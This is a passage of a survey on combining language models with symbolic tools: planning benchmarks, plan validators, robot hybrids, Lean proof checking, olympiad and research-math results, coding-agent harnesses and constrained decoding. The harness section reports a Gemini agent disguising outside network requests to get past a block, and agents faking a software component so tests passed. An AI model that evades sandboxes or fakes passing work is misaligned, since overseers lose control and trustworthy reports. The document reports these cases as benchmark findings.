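Marcus and Chan agree that the models execute long procedures unreliably by hand and reliably through an interpreter, so the interpreter clearly helps. Meyerson and colleagues' million-move run shows that this puzzle can be solved without one, though doing so costs far more.

The rebuttal was partly a joke. Lawsen had Anthropic's Claude Opus write most of it and, according to The Decoder, later said that it was full of errors and was never meant seriously. By then many people had shared it as a serious rebuttal. Shin (2025) had discussed it at a machine-learning journal club as the work of Anthropic researchers, and later published a correction but added that the satire worked because it raised legitimate concerns. The River Crossing objection was sound enough that the Apple group changed their experiments.

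### Later runs of the puzzles

Several groups then tried to find out why the models fail. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* had models solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, and had pairs of models take turns. They still struggled at around 8 disks, so answer length was not the only cause. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) gave a model a tool that made each move and showed the resulting position. The model no longer had to keep track of the disks, but it failed at about the same number of them. Its prompt explained how to use the tool but not how to solve the puzzle, so the model still had to choose each move itself.

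*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) asked models for the first c moves of a 10-disk puzzle, with the disks numbered in random order so that a memorized solution would be useless. Accuracy again collapsed as c grew. The decline fitted a formula for small random errors that accumulate, which the paper takes as evidence that the collapse was not a failure of reasoning.

Shojaee and colleagues had argued against randomness as the cause, because DeepSeek-R1 did no better when it always chose the most probable token. At 8 disks it solved none of the puzzles this way, compared with 18% under ordinary sampling. But this setting only removes the randomness in choosing tokens. The most probable token can still be wrong, and there are more chances for such an error in a long answer.

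### PlanBench and renamed actions

Critics of language models had made a similar case about planning since 2022, when Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues at Arizona State University introduced the tests that became PlanBench. Its best-known part has 600 Blocks World problems with at most five blocks. A second version, Mystery Blocksworld, keeps the same logic but renames everything, so that picking up a block becomes "attack", putting it down "succumb", and stacking it on another "overcome". The renaming makes no difference to a planner, but it prevents a model from relying on what it has read about blocks.

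In 2024 Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati published results for several models, which had to answer without a worked example:

| System | Ordinary names | Renamed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35% | under 1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 63% | 1% |
| o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model | 98% | 53% |
| Fast Downward, a planner | 100% | 100% |

Models before o1-preview apparently relied almost entirely on the familiar names. Reasoning training narrowed the gap considerably, but o1-preview still solved only about 24% of larger problems needing at least 20 steps. It also returned a plan for more than half of the unsolvable problems that Valmeekam and colleagues gave it.

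Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, set a much harder test, and have since updated it with Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model from Google. They generated 360 new problems in eight categories, including Blocks World problems with up to 477 blocks. The models worked without tools, and VAL checked every plan. The classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per problem. The numbers of problems solved were:

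| System | Ordinary names | Random strings as names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA, a standard planner | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a 2023 competition winner | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more problems than any of the planners with ordinary names, and about as many as the best one with random names. Its chains of thought show that it often recognized familiar puzzles, such as the box-pushing game Sokoban, despite the random names. The totals show no sign that this helped, since with random names it lost seven problems in the four categories it recognized and seven in the four it never recognized.

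A planner is therefore no longer necessary to do well on average on problems like these. Corrêa and colleagues tested only whether a system finds some valid plan, and they say that planners still have a decisive advantage when the task is to find the shortest one. Planners also need far less computing power. They typically solve a problem in seconds on one processor core, while the models need large numbers of graphics processors. Which system does better also depends on the type of problem. Gemini solved 44 of 45 problems about making sandwiches for children and the planner Scorpion Maidu solved 23, but on problems about planetary rovers Gemini solved 16 and Scorpion Maidu 31.

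Planners and language models also fail differently. A planner that runs out of time returns no plan, whereas a language model can return one that looks complete but breaks a rule at step 150. Corrêa and colleagues could discard such plans only because they checked them with VAL, a plan validator.

### A loop with outside critics

Kambhampati and colleagues proposed a way to use that kind of checker in 2024, in a paper whose title says that language models can't plan but can help with planning. They call it LLM-Modulo:

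1. The language model proposes a plan.
2. Another component converts the plan into the format that each critic needs.
3. The critics examine it. *Hard critics*, such as VAL, check whether the plan is correct. *Soft critics*, which may themselves be language models, judge matters such as style or the user's preferences.
4. If a hard critic rejects the plan, a controller collects the objections and sends them back to the model, which proposes another plan.
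5. The loop ends when the critics accept a plan or the number of rounds runs out.

In the delivery example, the model would receive a message that the truck and the package are in different cities at step 1. The loop can't return a plan that breaks a rule checked by a hard critic, but it may return no plan if the model never produces a valid one. With GPT-4 and VAL, the loop solved 82% of ordinary Blocks World problems within 15 rounds but only about 10% of the renamed ones.

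Anyone who can give the plan checker VAL a complete PDDL description can give the same description to a planner, and planners solve small Blocks World problems almost instantly. Having a language model propose plans and revise them after a checker finds errors makes more sense when people can formalize only some of the requirements. For a holiday itinerary, code can check the budget and whether the flight times overlap, but not whether the traveler will enjoy the trip.

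A system can also apply the rules while the model is writing the plan. In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026), a model that takes in images explores a simulated home and writes a formal description of what it finds. Software then allows only actions whose preconditions hold at each step, and Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) looks for a sequence that reaches the goal. Open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters did substantially better this way than larger models that chose actions directly from images, and generated fewer tokens. The plans still depend on the formal description, so they can't include a cup that the model overlooked.

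### When the model is its own critic

Asking the language model to check its own plans would avoid the need for a formal description. Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati tried this in 2023 with GPT-4 on 100 Blocks World problems. GPT-4 solved 40 on its own, 55 when a second copy of GPT-4 criticized its plans, and 88 when VAL, an external plan checker, did.

The second copy accepted 54 of 55 valid plans but also 38 of 45 invalid ones, so the loop often stopped at a bad plan. The section on search discusses this problem of verifiers that accept wrong answers.

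Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati extended the comparison in 2024 to the 24 Game and to graph coloring, where linked points in a network must have different colors. GPT-4 could do worse when it criticized its own answers than when it made a single attempt, because it also rejected correct answers. An exact checker improved its results a great deal, and most of that improvement remained when the checker gave no explanation and GPT-4 just tried again. Much of the benefit therefore came from stopping only at a correct answer, and less from GPT-4 learning from its errors.

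Both studies used GPT-4, which wasn't trained as a reasoning model. Current models do much of their checking inside the chain of thought. Gemini 3.1 Pro probably does this fairly well, since it solved 245 problems, but it returned no valid plan for the other 115. Its own checking also can't guarantee that a plan is valid, whereas VAL's can.

### The Tufts robot study

In a robot, a plan can be right and still fail because the gripper drops a block. Duggan, Lorang and colleagues (2026), in *The Price Is Not Right*, compared two approaches on a simulated robot arm that played the Tower of Hanoi with blocks. One was π0, a *vision-language-action model* (VLA) from the company Physical Intelligence. A VLA is a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. The other was a neurosymbolic hybrid developed at Tufts University, which works as follows:

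1. An image-recognition network estimates where the blocks are.
2. A classical planner finds the sequence of moves from a PDDL description.
3. Small neural networks, each trained for one skill such as picking up a block, carry out the moves.

Duggan and colleagues trained two versions of π0. The end-to-end version received only the instruction "Play Towers of Hanoi", while the planner-guided version received the correct next step each time, such as "Pick the blue block".

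| | π0, end-to-end | π0, planner-guided | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a single move | 87% | 59.6% | 99% |
| Success with three blocks | 34% | 0% | 95% |
| Success with four blocks | 0% | 0% | 78% |
| Energy per three-block game | 8.0 kJ | 6.9 kJ | 0.8 kJ |
| Training time | 40 hours | 40 hours | 34 minutes |
| Training energy | 68.5 MJ | 64.9 MJ | 0.85 MJ |

The hybrid used about a tenth as much energy as π0 per three-block game and about an eightieth as much for training. π0's training figure covers only the additional training for this task, not its original training.

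The three-block results reveal little about planning. The game takes seven moves, so if each move succeeded independently, the single-move success rates would predict complete games 38% of the time for the end-to-end version, 3% for the planner-guided version and 93% for the hybrid. The actual figures were 34%, 0% and 95%, so the planner-guided version failed every game despite having a perfect plan. The match between predicted and actual rates is partly luck, because failures clustered early in the game, but Duggan and colleagues also attribute most of the failures to imprecise movements.

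The four-block game is better evidence about generalization. The same calculation predicts that the end-to-end version would succeed 12% of the time, but it never succeeded and seemed to repeat the movements for three blocks. Neither it nor the hybrid had seen a four-block game before, but the hybrid's planner worked out a longer sequence. The planner-guided version received the right instruction but also moved the block as it would in a three-block game.

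Each system had some advantages in this comparison. π0 trained on 300 recordings, half of them complete games with three blocks, while the hybrid trained on only 50 recordings of single pick-and-place tasks. The hybrid inferred the rules of the game, as a PDDL description, from its recordings. But people labeled the steps in those recordings and specified which steps could follow one another, and the user gave it the start and the goal. π0 received none of this help. The hybrid's image recognition and skills were also specific to these blocks, whereas π0 is a general model that developers can adapt to many tasks. Duggan and colleagues trained π0 with a default setting meant for a different kind of movement data, though they report that turning it off didn't change the overall pattern.

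In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus says the study "very much vindicates" the Apple paper, but points out that the hybrid is purpose-built. The study is good evidence that a planner with specialized skills is more reliable and more efficient on a narrow task with fixed rules. It tested only one vision-language-action model, in simulation, so it can't show that a hybrid is necessary.

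Duggan and colleagues also asked GPT-5 to plan the games from pictures of the start and the goal. It gave the best possible plan in 42 of 50 cases and an invalid one in the other 8. They took this as evidence that such models are unreliable planners, but a plan checker would help here. If the errors were independent, rejecting invalid plans and asking once more would reduce the failures from 16% to under 3%. Two small open models never produced a valid plan, so checking wouldn't have helped them.

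Hybrids that add symbolic parts to an existing VLA have shown smaller gains on real robots. *NS-VLA* (2026) breaks each instruction into a sequence of basic steps and tracks which one the robot has reached. It succeeded in 60 of 100 trials, compared with 40 for an ordinary VLA. *SkipVLA* (2026) uses a classical planner for part of the motion, so the robot runs its neural network less often. It cut the energy used per successful trial by 29% with one VLA and 52% with another.

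## Mathematical proof with and without a proof checker

A proof assistant checks the steps of a mathematical argument, much as a plan checker such as VAL checks that a sequence of actions reaches its goal. Some mathematicians have used proof assistants for decades. Since 2025, language models have also proved very hard theorems in ordinary prose, with no software checking the steps. In mathematics, researchers can therefore compare systems with and without an exact checker, sometimes on the same problems.

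### What a proof assistant checks

Lean, the proof assistant behind most of this work, can state and prove a simple theorem in two lines:

```
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) : Q ∧ P :=
  ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

The first line states that for any two propositions P and Q, given an assumption h that both are true, Q ∧ P is true. The second line is the proof. The assumption h contains a proof of P, called h.1, and a proof of Q, called h.2, and the angle brackets put them together in reverse order. Lean would report an error for ⟨h.1, h.2⟩, because the first item must be a proof of Q and h.1 is a proof of P.

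Lean treats a statement as a type, much as "whole number" is a type in a programming language, and a proof as an object of that type. A small part of Lean called the *kernel* checks a proof by checking that the object has the right type, which takes no insight.

Long proofs are tedious to write as a single object, so people use *tactics*, commands that build the object piece by piece. Some tactics are elaborate programs, such as linarith, which tries to derive an inequality by combining others. A tactic may contain bugs, and a language model may suggest a useless one, but neither can get a false theorem accepted, because the kernel checks the finished object regardless of how it was built. A reader has to trust the kernel, the axioms and the statement of the theorem, but not the proof's author. Other programmers have written separate kernels, so a skeptic can check a proof with a second one.

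Lean lets an author leave a gap, marked "sorry", or add a new axiom, and a proof that relies on either is worth little. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) explains how AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's proof system, deals with this. While AlphaProof works on one part of a proof, its software closes the other parts with a temporary axiom. The ordinary version of Lean then checks each finished proof, and a further command confirms that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms.

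### A model that suggests and an engine that deduces

AlphaGeometry, which DeepMind introduced in 2024, doesn't use Lean. It joins a language model to a deduction engine that has its own rules for geometry:

1. The user enters the problem as a formal list of points and the relations between them.
2. The engine applies its rules over and over until no new fact follows. One rule is that two triangles whose sides match also have matching angles.
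3. If the desired conclusion is among the facts, the proof is finished. Otherwise, the language model suggests another point to add to the figure.
4. The engine starts again with the larger figure.

Suppose the problem is to prove that a triangle with AB = AC has equal angles at B and C, and the engine deduces nothing useful from the three points alone. The model suggests adding D, the midpoint of BC. Now BD = DC, AB = AC, and the triangles ABD and ACD share the side AD. The triangles are therefore congruent, so the angles at B and C are equal.

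In geometry, it makes sense for a symbolic engine to derive facts and a language model to suggest points to add to the figure. The engine can derive every fact about a given figure because their number is limited, but there is no limit to the points someone could add and no rule for which one will help. In DeepMind's test on 30 olympiad geometry problems, the engine solved 14 by itself and 25 with the model's suggestions. GPT-4, writing whole proofs in words, solved none, though current models are far better at mathematics.

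### AlphaProof's search through Lean steps

AlphaProof applies AlphaZero's tree search to Lean, with tactics as the moves. A transformer with 3 billion parameters suggests tactics and estimates how many steps remain.

Hubert and colleagues had to change the search in two ways. A tactic is a piece of text, so the program can't list every possible one. Instead it samples some, and takes more samples at positions it visits often. A tactic can also split a goal into several parts that all need proof. The program values such a position by its hardest part and gives that part priority, so it doesn't spend long on the easy parts of a proof that can't be completed.

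DeepSeek's attempt to use tree search for R1 failed partly because its value network couldn't evaluate small steps of reasoning. The proof checker Lean makes this much easier, because it immediately rejects an invalid step and reports exactly what remains to be proved. A value network can still misestimate how close a proof is to completion, but that only wastes search time.

Training AlphaProof required far more formal problems than people had ever written. Hubert and colleagues therefore trained a Gemini model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. It wrote many versions of each, about 80 million statements in all. Experts checked one translation for each of 50 olympiad problems and judged 60% correct, with 81% correct in algebra but only 33% in combinatorics. The errors did little harm in training, because a mistranslated problem is still a definite statement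 that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove. AlphaProof learned from whichever proofs and disproofs Lean confirmed.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof keeps training after it receives the question. A Gemini model writes hundreds of thousands of variants, such as special cases and generalizations, and AlphaProof practices on them until it can prove the original. Hubert and colleagues measured how much each kind of extra computing helped on past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and the Putnam, a contest for undergraduates. A TPU is a Google chip for AI:

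| Computing per problem | IMO problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Searching 360 times as long raised AlphaProof's solve rate by only 10 to 12 percentage points. Training also reduced the need for search. By the end of its main training, AlphaProof solved about 30% of the IMO problems with 300 simulations each. Earlier versions could not match that even with far more simulations. The main training took about 80,000 TPU-days, and translating the training problems into formal language took another 100,000.

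### Three Olympiads

The IMO is the leading mathematics contest for school students. Contestants write full proofs for six new problems, worth seven points each, over two days with four and a half hours per day. AI systems with and without proof checkers have attempted the same problems, which makes the contest close to an experiment on the effect of a checker.

| System | Result | How it worked | Who graded it |
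|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, 2024 | 28 of 42 | Formal proofs, two to three days, after experts translated the problems | The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers |
| Google's Gemini Deep Think, 2025 | 35 | Prose, contest time, no tools | IMO coordinators |
| OpenAI's experimental model, 2025 | 35 | Prose, contest time, no tools | Three former IMO medalists |
| Harmonic's Aristotle, 2025 | Five of six problems | Lean proofs, guided by informal reasoning | Lean |
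| RedNote's dots-note-3.0, 2026 | 42 | Time limit, no human help | IMO organizers |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, 2026 | 42 | Prose, no tools | Three language models, plus human experts for a sample |
| Axiom Math's AxiomProver, 2026 | 42 | Lean proofs | An investor's own test |

In 2024, Lean's library lacked much of the geometry needed even to state olympiad problems, so AlphaGeometry 2 attempted the geometry problem and AlphaProof the other five. Experts still translated those five into Lean by hand, after the judges said that they mainly wanted to test proving, not translation. One combinatorics problem was so awkward to translate that the experts' first attempts failed for a day.

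Four of the problems required an answer as well as a proof, for example "find all functions". A Gemini model that could run Python suggested 500 answers for each. AlphaProof then refuted 99% of the wrong answers on problem 1 and 98% on problem 2, but only 7% on problem 6. It proved all three, including problem 6, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, and neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Their combined score was one point short of a gold medal.

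A year later, two systems reached gold-medal scores without a formal language. Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that Google's model worked directly from the official problem texts and explored several solutions in parallel. Google had given it a collection of good solutions to other problems and some general hints. OpenAI's general-purpose model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet access, according to Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025). The programmer Simon Willison notes in a blog post with the same title as Google's that neither system used Lean, which would have counted as a tool. OpenAI had declined an invitation to a Lean version of the contest.

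These results show that a model can score 35 without using a proof checker while it answers. They are less informative about training, because Google trained its model partly on "theorem-proving data", which may have included formal proofs.

The rise from 28 to 35 doesn't show that prose works better than Lean, because the 2025 models were a year newer and the problems were different. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* argues that the five solved problems of 2025 were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved. Comparing systems within one year is more informative. *Aristotle* (2025) describes a system from the startup Harmonic that drafts intermediate results in ordinary mathematical language, translates them into Lean and searches for formal proofs. It solved the same five problems as Google's and OpenAI's models,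 and none of the three systems solved the sixth, so the contest could not show which approach was better.

Formal results can also be hard to compare. In *IMO 2025 problem statements*, Myers (2025) published unofficial Lean versions of the problems and pointed out that all five non-geometry problems asked contestants to determine an answer. If a translator writes the correct answer into the Lean statement, the system only has to prove it, which can be much easier. Myers said that groups reporting formal results deserved criticism if they didn't use a shared version.

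In 2026 several AI systems had perfect scores at the maths Olympiad, which only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, describes the model from RedNote, a Chinese social media company, and The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* adds Huawei's system Celia. The Standard also describes a test in which Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the questions to systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI and Axiom Math, and all four scored the full 42 points.

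Axiom's system shows that formal proof no longer needs human translators at this level. According to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026), AxiomProver translates a problem from ordinary language into Lean and develops the proof there. Lean systems have done equally well in other contests. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that two systems, including AxiomProver, solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam, and another solved 11. So systems don't need a checker to solve olympiad problems, and using one no longer lowers their scores.

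### When another model grades the proof

Reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt. Prose proofs are hard to score, so DeepSeek left proofs out of R1's training. Sheryl Hsu, one of the OpenAI researchers behind the 2025 result, told Scientific American that the ability to grade outputs other than single answers contributed a lot to that result.

A *learned proof grader* is a language model that reads a proof and scores it. DeepSeek explained how it trained one when it released DeepSeekMath-V2 in November 2025:

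1. Human experts scored proofs that a model had written. A complete and rigorous proof received 1, a sound proof with minor gaps 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one 0.
2. The grader learned to write a list of the flaws in a proof and then a score. Its reward was 1 − |s − s′|, where s is the human score and s′ its own, so it earned half the reward if it gave 0.5 to a perfect proof.
3. A grader can arrive at the right score by inventing flaws, so another model checked whether the flaws it listed were real.
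4. The proof-writing model trained with the grader's score as its reward, and also learned to review its own proofs.

DeepSeekMath-V2 reached gold-medal level on the 2025 IMO problems without a proof assistant.

Like other learned scorers, a grader can accept wrong answers, and error rates vary widely. In Rao and colleagues' study (see the section on search), human experts rejected more than a quarter of the solutions that an automatic verifier had accepted.

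Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports a more encouraging result. The model wrote four proofs for each of the six 2026 IMO problems. For each problem, a language model drafted marking criteria, which Anthropic checked against published solutions. Three models judged each proof separately, and all three accepted all 24. Human experts marked one proof for each problem, chosen in advance, and gave all six full marks.

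This is good evidence that Opus 5 solves olympiad problems consistently, but weaker evidence that the graders can detect errors. If the model made no mistakes, there were no wrong proofs for the panel to catch. Six proofs is also a small sample. Even if a third of the accepted proofs had been wrong, six random ones would all have been right about 9% of the time. Two of the three judges were Anthropic models, which may share blind spots with the model that wrote the proofs.

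### Error rates on research problems

Olympiad problems are designed to have elegant solutions using school mathematics. First Proof, a project by a group of mathematicians, instead tests AI on research problems that mathematicians have solved but whose solutions they haven't published. Its second test, whose results were released in June 2026, had ten problems. Experts marked the answers and counted a proof as correct if any flaws were minor and easy to repair.

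*AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that ChatGPT-5.5 Pro got four or five of ten problems right, and the best system six or seven, depending on how borderline proofs are counted. So without an exact checker, a leading commercial system was wrong about half the time on this kind of problem. With so few problems, that estimate is rough. Five right answers would also be quite compatible with a true success rate of 30% or 70%.

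ChatGPT-5.5 Pro combines several models, and developers commonly use some models to check the work of others, so it had some help. The winning system, built by researchers at ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, had the same model at its core but could also query a "council" that included Claude and Gemini. The council seems to have helped it solve about two more problems.

In October, First Proof repeated the test with ten new problems and newer models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven and the council system, now based on Astra, solved nine, according to First Proof (2026). The council cost $1,888, about fifty times as much as Astra alone, which cost $36. A system based on Kimi K3, an open model from Moonshot AI, made major errors in every proof. This time a wrong answer lost points, to encourage systems to submit nothing when they couldn't solve a problem. About 30 referees marked the answers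 without knowing which system had written them (First Proof, *Third Batch*, 2026).

A mathematician who receives an AI-generated proof can't tell from the average quality of such proofs whether that one is good. Lauren Williams, a Harvard mathematician on the First Proof team, called marking AI solutions "kind of a painful, thankless task". An exact proof checker would save most of that work.

### Finding a proof and certifying one

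AlphaProof uses Lean during its search, running every move through it. Lean can also be used afterwards, to confirm an ordinary proof that a model has already written. Several of the major results of 2026 include a formal proof, and the order of events indicates whether Lean was used to find the proof or to confirm it.

The clearest case is the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) dates the proof to October 18 and its Lean version to the following day, so Lean certified a proof that already existed. By comparison, Thomas Hales's project to formalize a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took from 2003 to 2014.

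The Navier–Stokes result from September is harder to classify. About 10,000 OpenAI agents worked for 88 hours and proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). A computer has checked the proof, which is evidence that it is correct but not that the agents needed a checker to find it. In a group that large, a checker could be useful long before the end, because an agent that builds on another's result inherits its mistakes, but the final certificate doesn't show whether the agents used one that way. In November, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a proof without an outside force, made with heavy use of AI. It also has a computer-checkable version, which likewise doesn't show whether a checker was needed to find the proof.

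On November 23 Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026). The problem compares two ways of reducing a grid of numbers to a single number. For a grid with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. There are fast methods for computing the determinant of a large grid, but the theorem shows that computing the permanent with only additions and multiplications takes a number of operations that grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the grid. Both proofs came with versions in the proof checker Lean, which is especially valuable for a problem of this importance. Howlett notes that refereeing a typical proof takes half a year or more.

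The largest set of results came on October 6, when OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems out of about 4,000 it had posed, a success rate of about 9%. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that 63% solved the problem in full and another 27% solved special cases. Only 42% of the solutions had a complete Lean certificate, and the rest depended on checks by models and human readers. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three solutions and repaired 14, nearly 5% of the total. The paper notes that repairs are normal in advanced mathematics and that readers had not had much time to find errors. These results are evidence that a model can solve research problems without certifying every step, and also that some of the solutions will be wrong.

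Other systems use Lean throughout. Aristotle and AxiomProver have each produced Lean proofs that solve open problems posed by Paul Erdős. Axios reported in May 2026 that five leading journals had accepted papers that were written by people and contained AxiomProver's proofs. So a checker can help to find new mathematics, but results from 2026 don't suggest that a model must work in Lean to do so. The checker mainly makes the result easier to trust, which can matter a great deal for proofs that few people can follow.

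### What an accepted proof leaves open

*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) credits AlphaProof's checked proofs with "completely eliminating" hallucinations. This is right about the steps of a proof, but Lean checks them against the formal statement it is given, which may differ from the one the mathematician intended.

Lean's conventions cause some of the differences. Subtracting one natural number from another in Lean never gives a result below zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. The claim that n − 1 is less than n for every natural number n is false in Lean, because 0 − 1 is 0. A translation can also contain assumptions that contradict each other, for example that x is below 0 and above 1. Any conclusion then follows, and Lean will accept a proof of it. Hubert and colleagues found false statements and contradictory assumptions in miniF2F, a published set of formal contest problems, and corrected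 them before testing AlphaProof.

A program can sometimes compare two translations. While improving their translator, Hubert and colleagues had AlphaProof try to prove that each new Lean statement was equivalent to one that an expert had written. This requires an expert's version, so for a new research problem somebody usually has to read the formal statement. That is still much less work than reading the proof. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* explains that the reader only needs to understand the technical terms in the theorem. But research often uses concepts that Lean's library doesn't define, and then the reader must check the new definitions as well. When Leech and colleagues published their review on October 10, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements of OpenAI's 372 problems matched the originals.

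Lean also can't check whether people understand a proof, whether it is well written, or whether it credits earlier work. In the third First Proof test, only four of Astra's ten solutions gave adequate credit to earlier work. Nine of the council system's ten answers were correct, but a third of its answers received negative average marks for their writing.

People can still learn from a proof that a model found. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer described recognizing a trick from earlier papers in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". The trick replaces a geometric space with a related object from ergodic theory, a branch of mathematics about long-run averages. Sauer called the solutions "deeply creative". Recognizing the trick required someone who already knew the method and could read the argument, which would not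 have been possible with a file that only Lean can follow.

### Proofs about software

Programmers can also state properties of a program as theorems. A proof can cover every possible input, while tests can cover only a tiny fraction, since even a 16-byte input has about 3 × 10^38 possible values. Such proofs used to take a great deal of work. The formal verification of seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

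In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Claude had to fix bugs in some of the libraries first. The checker also helps find faults, because a proof that a faulty program is safe can't pass until someone fixes the program or weakens the claim.

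The case for needing a checker is stronger here than in the Olympiad. A language model might correctly judge the same code safe, but that judgment can't guarantee safety for every input, however often the model has been right before. The difficult part is deciding what to prove. For one library for RISC-V chips, the theorem is that single-threaded test programs built from it can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The theorem doesn't cover larger inputs or multiple threads, and it doesn't establish that the library returns correct answers.

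## Tools, output constraints and the software around the model

Solvers, plan checkers and proof assistants each do one kind of exact reasoning. Most people who use a language model at work have a more ordinary setup, in which the model can run programs through software that handles its requests. Coding agents such as Claude Code work this way, and they are central to a debate over whether the industry has already adopted neurosymbolic AI.

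### One turn of a coding agent

Suppose an online shop ignores its own discounts, and a developer asks a coding agent to fix the problem. A turn goes as follows:

1. The harness sends the model the conversation so far, with the developer's request and a description of the available tools.
2. The model replies with an action it wants to take, such as running the test for prices.
3. The harness compares the action with its permission rules, then runs it, refuses it or asks the developer.
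4. The harness adds the output to the conversation, for example "expected 90, got 100".
5. The model reads the output and requests another action, such as editing a line of code.

The central loop is short:

```
while True:
    reply = model(conversation)
    conversation.append(reply)
    if not reply.actions:
        break
    for action in reply.actions:
        if permitted(action):
            conversation.append(run(action))
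        else:
            conversation.append("Not permitted")
```

Only the second line calls the neural network. The rest is ordinary code that has nothing to do with prices, discounts or how to find a bug.

| Decision | Who or what makes it |
|---|---|
| Which file to open and what to change | The model |
| Whether a command may run | Coded rules, the user, or in some harnesses a second model |
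| What the command does | The interpreter or operating system, exactly |
| Whether the tests pass | The test program, exactly |
| Whether the tests cover what the developer wanted | Whoever wrote them, which may be the model |
| Whether the work is finished | The model, within coded limits |

Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, read the source code of eleven harnesses and found that they divide the work between the model and the software differently. The smallest, mini-SWE-agent, has about 100 lines of code and one tool, which runs commands. Claude Code has 43 tools, but its loop still stops when the model ends its turn. Hermes continues the loop if the model has changed code and tries to finish without testing it again. Google's Gemini CLI stops after five identical requests in a row. After three, OpenCode asks the user what to do.

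An instruction to a model works differently from a rule enforced by code. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) calls an instruction in a project file a preference, a permission rule a control, and a sandbox a boundary that the operating system enforces. The coding benchmark *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) replaced an instruction not to edit the tests with code that undoes any such edits. It also blocked all network traffic except to the model. In one run, Google's Gemini disguised a request for outside software as traffic to the model, but the block still stopped it.

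Passing the tests is also weaker evidence than it looks. Some agents that couldn't download a software component made a fake one. Their work passed the tests in their own workspaces but failed when Dan and colleagues applied only the agents' changes to a fresh copy of the project.

### Forcing the output into a format

A harness can act only on requests it can read. Most harnesses expect JSON, a standard format for labeled data, in which a calendar request might include {"attendee": "Leo", "duration_minutes": 30}. One missing quotation mark can make the whole request unreadable.

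*Constrained decoding* prevents this. Before the model produces each token, a program works out which tokens the format's grammar allows next. It sets the probability of all the others to zero and scales up the rest so that they add up to 100%:

P_C(s) = P(s) / Z if the grammar allows token s, and 0 otherwise,

where P(s) is the model's own probability for s, and Z is the total probability of the allowed tokens. This is a symbolic component that applies an exact rule at every token, but the rule concerns only the form of the output.

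Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) prove in *Constrained Decoding* that restricting a model's output to a format can't lower the chance of a right answer, provided the right answer fits the format and the prompt and any earlier reasoning stay the same. The method rules out outputs that break the format and divides the probabilities of the remaining ones by their total. That total is never more than 1, so the division can't lower the probability of an allowed answer.

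The proof depends on what counts as a correct answer. Suppose the question is whether 91 is prime. The model starts its reply with "The" 90% of the time, "Yes" 6% and "No" 4%. After "The", it explains that 91 is 7 × 13 and answers correctly. If the grammar allows only "Yes" or "No", their total probability Z is 0.1, so the model answers "Yes" 60% of the time and "No" 40%. It can no longer work out the factors before answering, and a person reading the replies would see accuracy fall from 94% to 40%. In the proof, accuracy rises from 4% to 40%, because any reply that breaks the format counts as wrong, even if its answer is right.

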